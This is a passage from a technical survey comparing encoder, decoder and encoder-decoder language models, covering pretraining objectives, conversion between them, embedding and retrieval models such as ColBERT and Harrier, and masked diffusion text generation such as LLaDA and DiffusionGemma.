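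Every model processed 168 billion tokens of web text, using roughly the same amount of computation. The decoders had 4.8 billion weights and the encoder-decoders 11 billion. After pretraining, the team also trained each model on prompts for many tasks, a step called multitask fine-tuning, and tested it on tasks it had mostly not trained on. No prompt contained solved examples. The first test set has about 30 tasks with prompts written for GPT-3. The second has 11 tasks, each with several prompts that volunteers wrote to sound natural.

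| Design | Pretraining | GPT-3 prompts, before fine-tuning | GPT-3 prompts, after | Volunteers' prompts, before fine-tuning | Volunteers' prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoder | next token | 44.2 | 50.4 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Plain decoder | masked text | – | 47.1 | – | 50.3 |
| Prefix model | next token | 43.5 | 48.9 | 41.8 | 54.0 |
| Prefix model | masked text | – | 51.0 | – | 55.2 |
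| Encoder-decoder | next token | 39.9 | 44.2 | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Encoder-decoder | masked text | – | 51.3 | – | 60.6 |
| Guessing | | 32.9 | | 41.7 | |

The plain decoder did best immediately after pretraining. The masked-text models are missing from those columns because they were nearly useless at that stage. Halfway through pretraining, they scored between 34.6 and 37.8 on the GPT-3 prompts, while next-token models scored between 39.6 and 42.4.

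The decoder's lead is less solid than it looks. Before fine-tuning, no model was clearly better than guessing on the volunteers' prompts. The decoder's lead on the other set depends partly on prompts that OpenAI had tuned for a decoder, and partly on one task, LAMBADA, which requires predicting the last word of a passage and so resembles pretraining.

After multitask fine-tuning, the encoder-decoder trained on masked text overtook the plain decoder, beating it by 9.2 points on the volunteers' prompts and by 0.9 on the others. It already led every other design on the volunteers' prompts with a quarter of the pretraining.

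Wang and colleagues then tested converting trained models between the plain decoder and the prefix model, which have the same set of weights and differ only in the mask. A prefix model trained on masked text needed 105 billion further tokens to become as good at next-token prediction as a decoder trained from scratch on 168 billion. The opposite conversion took much less training, with masked training reaching the same loss 3.3 times faster from a decoder trained on next tokens than from scratch. After 51 billion tokens of masked training and the usual fine-tuning, the converted model scored 54.9 on the volunteers' prompts, compared with 52.1 for a decoder trained for another 51 billion tokens on next-token prediction instead.

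They therefore advised pretraining a left-to-right decoder first and converting a copy if needed, which yields both kinds of model for about 1.3 times the compute of one. BigScience's finished model, BLOOM, was a plain decoder.

This result makes it harder to explain why the largest models came to be trained left to right. Developers now fine-tune almost every large model on instructions and conversations before releasing it, and masked training performed better in a similar setting.

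### Weighing the reasons

In *What happened to BERT & T5?* (2024), Yi Tay, who had worked on these questions at Google, attributed much of the decline of masked training to what he calls low "loss exposure". BERT makes 77 predictions per full sequence, while a left-to-right model makes 511. Both do nearly the same computation, so a model trained with masking should learn far less from each operation.

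The measured disadvantage is much smaller than those counts suggest. In the BERT team's own tests, masked training converged only slightly more slowly than left-to-right training. One likely reason is that the visible tokens also matter, since the model has to read them all well to fill the gaps. Extending the loss to every token still helps, as the ELECTRA tests showed. But in Wang's experiment, the masked models had a loss on only 18% of their tokens, against 100% for the plain decoder, and the best of them still performed better after fine-tuning. Having a loss on fewer tokens is a disadvantage of masked training, but it can't by itself explain why the field abandoned the method for large models.

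A clearer reason, at least for BERT, is the amount of computation needed to generate text. In a decoder, a token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the system can store each token's keys and values and reuse them as the text grows. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the model then processes 1,099 tokens in total. Without stored keys and values, it processes 1,000 tokens for the first token of the answer, 1,001 for the second, and so on, for a total of 104,950. In an encoder, each added token changes the vectors of all the others, so the system can't reuse stored keys and values.

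T5 and prefix models mostly avoid this problem because they process the input once and then generate left to right, but they have trouble in conversations. When the user sends a second message, a prefix model has to let the earlier tokens attend to it, which makes their stored vectors out of date, whereas a plain decoder can keep its stored vectors and continue. Yi Tay considers this a real drawback of prefix models but thinks developers could work around it.

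He gives more weight to the wish for one model that does everything. Between 2018 and 2021 researchers moved from fine-tuning on single tasks to training on many at once, which was awkward with BERT because it used a separate output layer for each task. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025) likewise credits the decoder with combining understanding and generation in a single self-attention module, whereas an encoder-decoder has three kinds of attention. This argument is a good explanation of why nobody built a BERT with 100 billion weights, but it doesn't explain the decline of T5, which also handled every task with one model and one loss.

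Unlike GPT-3, T5 could not work from a prompt straight after pretraining. The difference was large, as masked models scored near chance in Wang and colleagues' tests. Few people were using multitask fine-tuning in 2020, so a developer who wanted a model that could follow a prompt had good reason to choose next-token prediction. By the time Wang and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could put masked models ahead, several companies had trained very large decoders.

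From then on, engineering effort probably reinforced the choice. Researchers developed faster attention code, methods for spreading a model over thousands of chips and the scaling laws mostly for decoders, and ModernBERT brought some of these improvements to encoders only in 2024. Encoder-decoders also have practical drawbacks. *UL2* (2022) points out that they have about twice as many weights for the same computation, so they take up about twice the memory. They also need fixed limits for input and output lengths, and padding shorter texts to those limits wastes computation. It is hard to measure how much the engineering effort mattered, since it went to decoders partly because they were already doing well.

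### Does reading both ways still help at scale?

A last argument comes from Yi Tay, who believes that bidirectional attention helps a lot in small models but is optional in large ones, though he says his evidence is mostly anecdotal.

Mikel Artetxe and colleagues tested this in 2022 and found otherwise in models with up to 6.7 billion weights. They distinguished bidirectional context, where a model can use the text on both sides of a gap, from bidirectional attention, where tokens can attend to later ones. Bidirectional attention helped with fine-tuning and with filling gaps, but it hurt next-token prediction and zero-shot use. These differences persisted as the models grew, and the team thought it might be worthwhile to build very large bidirectional models. Wang's largest model had 11 billion weights. Neither study tested models with hundreds of billions of weights, the size the largest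 decoders have reached, so the question is still open.

A decoder can use context from both sides of a gap without any change to its attention. A script cuts a passage out of the middle of a training text and moves it to the end. For example, if the script moves "crossing the river" in "I arrived after crossing the river at noon", the decoder reads "I arrived after", a gap marker and "at noon", then predicts the missing words from left to right. Programmers often want a model to complete code in the middle of a file, so this kind of training became common in models for code.

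*UL2* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) combined the rival training tasks in one model. In some training examples the model fills in short hidden stretches of text, as in T5. In others it fills in long stretches or as much as half of the text, or continues a text from a given point. The team published a model of this kind with 20 billion weights. Yi Tay, the paper's first author, now recommends gap-filling, which was BERT's training task, only as a supplement to next-token prediction. He says the mixture is fairly common in general-purpose models and that Google's PaLM 2 is probably the largest publicly disclosed to use it.

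### What current models use

*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) describes the GPT, PaLM, Llama and Gemini models as stacks of decoder layers without an encoder, and next-token prediction as the standard training objective. The developers of the strongest models disclose little more. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a Transformer trained to predict the next token, but omits its size and the rest of its design. Developers of open-weight models publish more, and the 2025 reports on Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both describe decoders pretrained on next-token prediction. The main exceptions are research models that generate text by filling in masks over several rounds, and the smaller encoders that companies still train for search and classification.

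## 2019–2026: encoders in search and classification, compared with decoders

Hugging Face recorded 90 million downloads of BERT base in March 2025, according to *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025). One program can download the same weights many times, so the number of users is much smaller, but a great deal of software was still using the 2018 model. Its main uses, classification and search, don't require generating text.

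### One vector per text

BERT can judge how well a document answers a query by taking both as one input, but it must then process each document again for every new query. Comparing every pair among 10,000 texts this way takes about 50 million passes through the network.

Sentence-BERT, which Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych introduced in 2019, turns each text into a single vector, usually by averaging its token vectors. A collection of 10,000 texts then needs only 10,000 passes through the model, and any two texts can be compared by their vectors. In 2020 Vladimir Karpukhin and colleagues applied the idea to question answering in Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), which uses one BERT for questions and another for passages. Such a search system encodes its whole collection in advance, so when a query arrives, it only has to encode the query and find the nearest vectors.

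Filling in hidden words doesn't teach a model to place a question close to its answer, so these systems need a further stage called contrastive training. For a query q with a matching passage d₁ and several wrong passages, the loss is:

L = −log [ exp(s(q, d₁) / T) / Σⱼ exp(s(q, dⱼ) / T) ]

Here s is the similarity of two vectors, often the cosine of the angle between them, and T is a temperature, as in distillation. If the matching passage has a similarity of 0.8 and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.3, then with T = 0.1 the matching passage gets a probability of 0.95, and the loss is 0.055. With T = 1 it would get only 0.43, because cosines lie between −1 and 1 and the softmax would hardly separate them.

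The wrong passages don't have to be collected separately, because each query can use the right passages for the other queries in its batch. With 32 pairs in a batch, each query has 31 wrong passages. Most are about something else entirely and are easy to reject, so developers often add "hard negatives", passages that look relevant but don't answer the question. For a query about the fees on a bank account, a hard negative might explain how to open the account.

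### One vector per token

A search system that represents each query and each document as a single vector can't reproduce every possible judgement about which documents are relevant. For example, if each vector is one number, three documents might have the values 1, 2 and 3. If the score is the product of the query and document values, every positive query ranks the third document first and every negative query ranks the first document first, so no query can put the second at the top. Longer vectors allow many more combinations, but their length still limits which sets of documents a query can separate from the rest by a clear margin, as Lac and Wu (2026) explain in *NeoMME*.

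ColBERT, published by Omar Khattab and Matei Zaharia in 2020, keeps a vector for every token. Its score for a query and a document is:

s(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

For each query token, the system finds the highest similarity to any token in the document, then adds up these values. Suppose a query has two tokens and a document has three. If the similarities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first query token and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4 for the second, the score is 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. The model still encodes documents without the query, so a system can store their vectors in advance.

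The disadvantage is that storage grows with the length of the text. Lac and Wu built an encoder for searching page images whose token vectors took up about 1.5 megabytes per document. By merging similar vectors and storing each number with fewer bits, they reduced this to 6 kilobytes and kept more than 95% of the search quality. An uncompressed single vector of 1,024 numbers takes about 4 kilobytes. Lac and Wu also caution that the proven advantage of multiple vectors comes from mathematical constructions and artificial tests, so it may not hold for every search task.

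### Finding documents for chatbots

Search by vectors is now also a component of chatbots. A chatbot can use a company's internal documents, for instance, only if they were in its training data or are in its prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation puts the relevant ones in the prompt:

1. An embedding model encodes all the documents, usually in short passages, and the system stores the vectors.
2. When a user asks a question, the same model encodes it, and the system fetches the passages with the nearest vectors.
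3. A second model, called a reranker, takes the question and one candidate passage at a time in a single input and scores the match.
4. The chatbot receives the question and the best few passages and writes the answer.

The slow method is practical in the third step because few candidates are left. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) reports that adding a reranker made retrieval more accurate and reduced the number of tokens AI agents used, probably because they had fewer irrelevant passages to process.

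### Ettin: matched encoders and decoders

Either an encoder or a decoder can produce the vectors. Earlier comparisons used models that differed in size, training text and training method, so Weller and colleagues trained matched pairs, called Ettin, in six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion weights. The encoder and decoder of each size have the same layers and trained on the same text. They differ only in the attention mask and the training task. The encoder predicts masked words, and the decoder predicts the next token.

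The recipe largely follows ModernBERT's and uses publicly available text. Five of the pairs trained on 2 trillion tokens. Limited compute held the largest pair to a third of that, and each of its models still took about 40 days to train on four GPUs. The recipe doesn't seem to have handicapped either kind of model, since both were strong for their size. The 150-million encoder slightly beat ModernBERT on GLUE, and the 1-billion decoder averaged 59.0 on ten tests made for decoders, compared with 56.6 for Meta's Llama 3.2 of about the same size.

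The table compares the pairs on three kinds of task. The search scores come from MS MARCO, a collection of real queries to the Bing search engine, and are higher when the relevant passage appears nearer the top of the first ten results. The generation column averages the ten decoder tests, without fine-tuning. To make an encoder answer, the team put three mask tokens after the text, had the model fill in the first, and repeated this for each new token.

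| Weights (millions) | MNLI, encoder | MNLI, decoder | Search, encoder | Search, decoder | Generation, encoder | Generation, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 79.5 | 77.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 32 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 35.1 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| 68 | 87.0 | 83.9 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400 | 91.3 | 88.2 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
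| 1,000 | 91.8 | 89.9 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

At every size, the encoder was better on MNLI and search, while the decoder was better at generation. On MNLI, the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2, above the 88.2 of a decoder more than twice as large, and the 400-million-parameter encoder beat the 1-billion-parameter decoder. In search, a 400-million-parameter decoder matched a 150-million-parameter encoder.

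The decoders' lead in generation grew from 1.3 points for the smallest pair to 8.3 for the largest, and the decoder with 400 million weights beat the encoder with 1 billion. The lead also depended on the test. At 400 million weights, the encoder did slightly better on multiple-choice science questions (35.6 against 33.6), which resemble classification, but it answered 6.4% of factual questions correctly, compared with the decoder's 18.3%.

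Besides accuracy, the training task affected which pronouns the models chose in a test about people in various occupations. The encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than the decoders did, but both favoured male pronouns over female ones.

### Retraining on the opposite task

The largest and best-trained models are decoders, so developers often convert a decoder for search or classification instead of training an encoder. To test this approach, Weller and colleagues trained each finished decoder to predict hidden tokens and each finished encoder to predict the next token. This extra training used 50 billion tokens per model, or a third of that for the 1-billion-parameter pair. The converted decoders learned to predict each hidden token from the vector at the previous position, because decoders make their predictions there.

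| Model | MNLI, 400M | Search, 400M | Generation, 400M | MNLI, 1B | Search, 1B | Generation, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 91.3 | 42.2 | 48.2 | 91.8 | 43.4 | 50.7 |
| Decoder, retrained on hidden words | 87.6 | 41.4 | 48.4 | 89.0 | 43.2 | 52.5 |
| Decoder | 88.2 | 39.9 | 53.1 | 89.9 | 41.7 | 59.0 |
| Encoder, retrained on next tokens | 89.4 | 39.7 | 49.1 | 90.5 | 40.8 | 52.2 |

On MNLI, retraining did not improve the decoders, and the two largest got slightly worse. Weller and colleagues concluded that continued training doesn't make up for starting with the wrong kind of model. Their search results support this less strongly, since the converted decoders came within 0.8 points of the encoders at every size and within about 0.1 at the smallest and largest. Turning an encoder into a decoder worked worst. The converted 1-billion-parameter encoder remained 6.8 points behind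 the matching decoder in generation and solved 18.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with the decoder's 32.0%.

### Next-token prediction first, then masking

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, reached a different conclusion about converted decoders. They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of English web text, then did more than 15,000 fine-tuning and evaluation runs. They trained some models only to predict masked words, some only to predict next tokens, and some to predict next tokens first and masked words afterwards. All the models could attend in both directions during fine-tuning.

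The table shows the results for models with 610 million weights. Each score is an average over three datasets and five fine-tuning runs.

| Share of training on next tokens, before masking | Classification | Name tagging | Question answering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| About a quarter | 87.9 | 93.1 | 67.8 | 79.9 |
| Half | 87.6 | 92.9 | 59.5 | 79.7 |
| About three quarters | 87.1 | 92.9 | 61.4 | 79.8 |
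| All | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |

Using next-token training for the first quarter of pretraining gave the best score in every column. Next-token training alone did much worse on question answering, as in the original BERT experiments.

The advantage over masking alone is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The difference in search is within the variation between fine-tuning runs. Most of the five-point gain in question answering comes from one dataset, on which the masked-only model's score was very unstable. The team hid 40% of the tokens in all these runs. A masked-only model trained with 20% hidden scored 87.6 on classification, 92.8 on name tagging and 65.0 on question answering. Against that model, the gains on classification and name tagging shrink from about 0.9 points to 0.3, although the 20% model was worse at search.

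### Why the two studies disagree

Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of training data. Next-token prediction gives a training signal from every token, so a model learns faster from a limited amount of text. With 2 trillion tokens instead of 100 billion, masked training can overtake it.

Some of the other team's results fit this explanation. After about 12 billion tokens, their next-token model scored 78.6 on classification and their masked model 72.5, but the masked model led by the end of training. On search, the benefit of starting with next-token training fell from 5.0 points in runs of 28 billion tokens to 0.3 in runs of 100 billion. On MNLI, however, the benefit was about one point at both lengths.

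The length of the masked phase may matter as much. Masked training made up only about 2% of all tokens in Ettin's converted decoders, but three quarters in the best mixture of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues. They also converted a decoder after 100 billion tokens of next-token training. With 5 billion tokens of masked training, it scored 78.2 on MNLI, well below the 82.6 of a model trained only on masked words. This resembles Ettin's result. With 52 billion, it scored 84.0, compared with 83.3 for the masked-only model after the same amount of extra training.

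The two studies can therefore both be right. Briefly converting a well-trained decoder probably doesn't produce the best possible encoder for classification, but an encoder can still benefit from starting out as a decoder. A direct test would be to train a model on next-token prediction over a trillion tokens and then on a comparable amount of masked text, and neither team did this.

### Which layers change

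Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, looked at why changing the training task helps. They adapted two pretrained ModernBERT encoders, one French and one English, to medical text. They switched the encoders to next-token prediction with a left-to-right mask, then returned to masked training for a final phase a tenth as long. The comparison models followed the usual approach of masked training throughout, on the same text and for the same time.

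In French, the switch raised the average score on eight medical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6 for the base model and from 63.0 to 64.2 for the large one. In English, the gains on eleven tasks were only 0.3 to 0.8 points. The proposed explanation is that the English encoder had probably already trained on medical papers, while the French one had trained on general web text and had more to learn.

They then repeated the French experiment, freezing the weights of some of the base model's 22 layers during one phase of training.

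| Training of the French base model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Masked words throughout | 58.9 |
| Next tokens, then masked words | 61.6 |
| The same, lowest 8 layers frozen during next-token training | 59.3 |
| The same, layers 9 to 15 frozen during next-token training | 61.2 |
| The same, lowest 8 layers frozen during the final masked phase | 61.2 |

Freezing the lowest layers during next-token training removed almost all the benefit, while freezing the middle layers hardly mattered. Next-token training also changed the vectors in the lowest layers at least five times as much as using a different random seed did, and the later masked training didn't undo the change. The likely reason is again that next-token training has a loss on every token.

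The improvement required changes to the low layers, but those changes alone were not enough. Copying the low layers from the better model into the one trained only on masked words slightly lowered the score, presumably because the layers above had adapted to different inputs. The freezing tests also cover only one small French model.

These results complicate the explanation based on the amount of data. The French encoder had already processed about a trillion tokens of masked text, yet next-token training still helped it learn a new subject from 10 billion tokens. If the amount of data matters, the relevant amount may be how much text covers the new subject. That would fit the English result, where the gain fell slightly, from 0.5 to 0.3 points, when the base model received five times as much medical text.

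### Turning decoders into encoders

LLM2Vec, published in 2024 by Parishad BehnamGhader and colleagues, popularised converting large decoders into text encoders. The method removes the left-to-right attention mask, trains the model to predict hidden tokens, and then applies contrastive training. Many later conversions skipped the hidden-token training or kept the left-to-right mask.

*BidirLM* (Boizard, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the study of mixed training, tested these steps separately on small Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. Removing the mask alone helped with tagging and search but lowered scores on judging entailment in several languages and on rating the quality of summaries. Adding 10 billion tokens of hidden-token training improved every task and raised the summary-rating scores by 8 to 9 points.

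Contrastive training produced vectors that scored more than 13 points higher on general embedding tests than those from hidden-token training, but on its own it lowered scores on tasks that fine-tune the whole model. Applying the two methods in sequence matched or beat either one alone on every task.

Converting a decoder can also weaken some of its existing abilities. After 30 billion tokens of English training, the Gemma model lost 7 points on searching Arabic text, and the Qwen model became worse at mathematics and code. The team recovered much of this loss by averaging the converted model's weights equally with the original's. Taking 20% of the training text from other languages, mathematics and code helped further.

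Averaging can also add skills. Boizard and colleagues averaged their Qwen encoder with a decoder that other developers had trained to detect unsafe text. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, the averaged model beat the unaveraged versions by a mean of more than a point. One practical reason to convert decoders is that developers can then reuse specialised models that would be expensive to retrain.

### Who leads the embedding benchmark

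The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is the main comparison of embedding models. *MMTEB* describes its multilingual version, which has grown to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. The tasks include search, classification, grouping texts by topic and measuring how similar two sentences are. The multilingual leaderboard averages scores on 131 of them.

Microsoft took first place there in spring 2026 with Harrier, which scored 74.3, compared with 72.3 for the previous leader. LLM Reference's *Harrier OSS v1 27B* recalculated the score from the benchmark's files in October and got the same result. Harrier is a decoder with 27 billion weights, about 250 times as many as BERT base. It represents a text by the vector of its last token, the only one that can attend to the whole text. The next two models in the table in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding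 model* also come from decoders and have about 12 and 8 billion weights. Oldridge reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 models, with 8 billion and 1 billion weights, had the best results on RTEB, a separate benchmark for search, as of 30 November 2026.

These rankings don't show that decoders make better embedding models. Harrier was trained on more than two billion examples, plus artificial ones written with GPT-5, and there is no encoder of its size to compare it with. Weller and colleagues expect that an encoder with 3 billion weights would beat the decoders of 7 billion or more that led the benchmark in 2025, but they are extrapolating from models with about 1 billion. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) points out that the order of the models also depends on how the benchmark combines its scores. The leaderboard counts only 78% of the tasks as new to Harrier,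 because its training data included some of the benchmark's datasets.

Much smaller models come fairly close. Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1* family includes versions with 600 million and 270 million weights, which score 69.0 and 66.5. The largest model scores 5.3 points higher than the 600-million version but has 45 times as many weights. It also produces vectors of 5,376 numbers instead of 1,024, so storing the vectors for 100 million passages takes about 2.2 terabytes instead of 0.4. Users can save storage by shortening vectors, and Google's *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) loses little accuracy when they cut its vectors to 256 numbers. Minkin's *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes an encoder that reduces computation by using only about 1.8 billion of its 10 billion weights for each token. It processed 25% more text per second than a 3-billion encoder that uses all its weights.

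A chatbot could also do these tasks directly, without any vectors. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (Lee, 2026) compared ten large language models with 26 embedding models on 37 tasks. The best language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 77.6, almost the same as the best embedding model's 77.2. The language models were better at searches that require reasoning, while the embedding models were better at classification. For comparable quality, though, a language model could cost up to 1,431 times as much, or $154 instead of 11 cents for one run through the tests.

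## 2019–2026: generating text by filling in masks

BERT fills gaps in sentences, so it should also be able to write a sentence that starts out as all gaps. Wang and Cho (2019) tested this in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, using Google's published weights. They gave BERT a row of 40 mask tokens, chose a position at random and drew a word from BERT's 100 most probable predictions for it. They repeated this many times, hiding and replacing one word at each step.

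Three people rated the fluency of each sample on a four-point scale. The first GPT, which has about as many weights as BERT base, averaged 2.80, BERT base 2.65 and BERT large 2.37. But BERT's texts were more varied. Wang and Cho used BLEU to measure how much phrasing each model's samples shared with one another, and GPT scored 40 while BERT base scored 10.

Wang and Cho justified the method by arguing that BERT is a Markov random field, a model that assigns a probability to every complete sentence. Cho posted a correction the same year, cited in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) as "BERT has a Mouth and must Speak, but it is not an MRF". In such a model, changing one word also changes the scores at all the other positions, but BERT's prediction for a single position leaves those changes out.

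BERT's training also prepared it badly for generating text. Training hid 15% of the tokens, so BERT could use about 34 words of a 40-word text to predict the rest. Generation started with all 40 words masked, and BERT had not been trained to make predictions without any visible words. The method was slow as well, because each pass through the network filled in only one word.

### Translating in a few passes

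In *Mask-Predict*, Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues (2019) addressed both problems for translation. They used an ordinary Transformer but removed the decoder's left-to-right mask. For each training example they hid a random number of the translation's words, from one to all of them, so the model was trained with every amount of context.

To translate, the system first predicts all the words at once. Before each further pass it hides the words with the lowest probabilities and predicts them again. In a three-pass example, the German source says that French combat troops had finished withdrawing on 20 November:

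1. The first pass gave "The departure of the French combat completed completed on 20 November."
2. The system hid 8 of the 12 tokens, counting the full stop, and produced "The departure of French combat troops was completed on 20 November."
3. It hid 4 tokens and produced "The withdrawal of French combat troops was completed on November 20th."

"Completed" is repeated because the model predicts each word independently of the words chosen at the other positions. Suppose a model gives "20 November" and "November 20" equal probability. Each position is then equally likely to get either word, so half of the results are "20 20" or "November November".

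Further passes remove most of these errors. On English–German translation, one pass scored 18.1 BLEU, and 16.7% of the tokens were repetitions. Four passes scored 25.9 with 1.1% repetitions, and ten passes scored 27.0. A left-to-right Transformer scored 27.7. A four-pass version ran more than three times as fast as the Transformer and scored about 2 points lower.

The model needs the length of the translation before it starts, so the encoder predicts it. The system tries several likely lengths and keeps the translation with the highest average probability. Using the true length would have added only 0.2 points. Distillation, which here means training on translations generated by a left-to-right Transformer, mattered much more. When Ghazvininejad and colleagues trained their model on the original human translations instead, the ten-pass score fell to 24.6.

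### Masked diffusion

Diffusion models became known for generating images. Training gradually turns a picture into random noise, and a network learns to reverse the process. In 2021 Jacob Austin and colleagues proposed four ways to damage text for the same purpose, according to *Taming Masked Diffusion Language Models via Consistency Trajectory Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Replacing tokens with masks became the most widely used. Each training step has four parts:

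1. Draw a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each token with a mask token with probability t.
3. Have a Transformer without a left-to-right mask predict all the hidden tokens.
4. Add up their losses and divide by t.

With M for the set of hidden positions and x̃ for the masked text, the loss is:

L = −E[ (1/t) Σ_{i∈M} log p(xᵢ | x̃) ]

E stands for the average over training texts, masking rates and random choices of which tokens to hide. As *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains, the weight 1/t makes up for the number of hidden tokens changing with the masking rate t. A 100-token text has about 10 hidden tokens when t is 0.1 and 90 when t is 0.9. Dividing by t turns both counts into about 100, so every masking rate has equal weight.

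This loss is also an upper bound on the negative log probability the model assigns to a text. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) connects it to models that reveal tokens one at a time in any order. For a fixed order, the log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of each token given those already revealed. Every token is hidden at the first step, and only one is hidden at the last. Each number of hidden tokens therefore comes up equally often, which is why t must be uniform. Averaged over all orders, the negative log probability equals L.

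A model that picks the order at random gives a text the average of its probabilities over all orders. The negative logarithm of an average is never larger than the average of the negative logarithms, so:

−log p(x) ≤ L

If a model gives a two-word text probability 0.2 when it fills in the words in one order and 0.1 in the other, the text's overall probability is the average, 0.15. The left side is then 1.90 and L is 1.96. Lowering L therefore raises the guaranteed minimum probability that the model gives to real text. Lowering BERT's loss doesn't guarantee this, because its fixed masking rate trains only the terms with about 15% of the tokens hidden.

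Perplexities calculated from L are upper limits for the same reason. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) reported a perplexity of at most 23.0 on the 1 Billion Word Benchmark for a model with 110 million weights, better than all earlier diffusion models.

To generate text, the system starts with the user's prompt followed only by masks. In each pass, it predicts every masked token, keeps the most confident predictions and masks the rest again. The table shows three passes in generating a six-word answer to "Where did she go in the boat?" Question marks stand for masks, and the probabilities are invented.

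| Pass | Input | Predictions for the hidden words | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ? ? ? ? ? ? | She 0.9, rowed 0.7, to 0.5, the 0.4, the 0.3, bank 0.4 | She, rowed |
| 2 | She rowed ? ? ? ? | to 0.9, the 0.8, river 0.5, river 0.3 | to, the |
| 3 | She rowed to the ? ? | river 0.8, bank 0.9 | river, bank |

The early passes repeat words, as in the translation example, but the system discards those low-confidence predictions. Unlike Mask-Predict, it never changes a word it has kept.

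The guarantee applies only to revealing tokens one at a time in random order, so it doesn't cover this faster procedure. Even so, choosing the most confident tokens raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 52.3% to 64.7% in a test by Nie and colleagues.

### LLaDA

Nie's team built LLaDA to test whether masked diffusion could match a large decoder. They trained its 8 billion weights from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B is the closest model in size, but Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Llama 2 7B is closer in the amount of training text. The table shows scores before fine-tuning.

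| | LLaDA 8B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (trillions) | 2.3 | 15 | 2 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 65.9 | 65.4 | 45.9 |
| Exam questions in Chinese (CMMLU) | 69.9 | 50.7 | 32.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.7 | 53.1 | 14.3 |
| Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | 72.5 | 79.1 | 76.0 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38.2 | 47.4 | 18.4 |

LLaDA did about as well as Llama 3 overall, but the large differences in mathematics and Chinese probably reflect the training text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, a stronger decoder of about the same size as Llama 3, was trained on 18 trillion tokens and had published scores of 74.2 on MMLU and 85.4 on GSM8K. A smaller experiment by Nie's team provides better evidence because it trained a diffusion model and a decoder on the same data, with the same architecture and 1.5 billion weights each. The two performed similarly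 overall on six tasks.

Seeing text on both sides helped LLaDA in a test that gave models a line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for either the next line or the previous one. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 82.7% of the next lines right but only 34.3% of the previous ones, while LLaDA, after fine-tuning, got 48.8% and 42.4%.

LLaDA took 1,024 passes to produce 1,024 tokens when writing answers for these benchmarks. Because every pass reprocessed the whole text, it needed about 1,000 times as many token computations as a decoder that stores keys and values. Using one pass for every two tokens lowered its GSM8K score to about 65.

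The fixed answer length caused a different problem. During fine-tuning, the team padded short answers with end markers. Because these are easy to predict, a system that keeps its most confident tokens first fills the answer with them. This cut the fine-tuned model's GSM8K score from 72.0 to 12.9. Dividing the answer into 32-token blocks and completing them from left to right raised it to 73.8.

### Speed and quality in 2026

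Later developers increasingly converted existing decoders instead of training from scratch, according to *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026). In *LLaDA2.0* (2025), Bie, Cao and colleagues scaled a model to 100 billion weights. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes converting the decoder Gemma 4 with less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original. The converted model has 25.2 billion weights and uses 3.8 billion of them for each token.

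DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of masks. Google DeepMind traces both ways of corrupting text to BERT's masking rule. The model works on blocks of 256 tokens. In each pass it keeps its highest-confidence predictions and puts new random tokens everywhere else. It can still change a token that it accepted earlier in the same block, which the basic masked method can't do. It stops when confidence is high and the predictions no longer change, after about 12 passes on average.

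The table gives Google DeepMind's measurements for one user at a time. The three tests cover graduate-level science questions (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench) and competition mathematics (AIME 2026).

| Model | Tokens per second | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 1,479 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, writing left to right | 204 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 84.2 |
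| Gemma 4, with speculative decoding | 303 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 88.3 |
| Mercury 2 (Inception Labs) | 600 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 91.7 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash, 100 billion weights | 375 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 80.0 |
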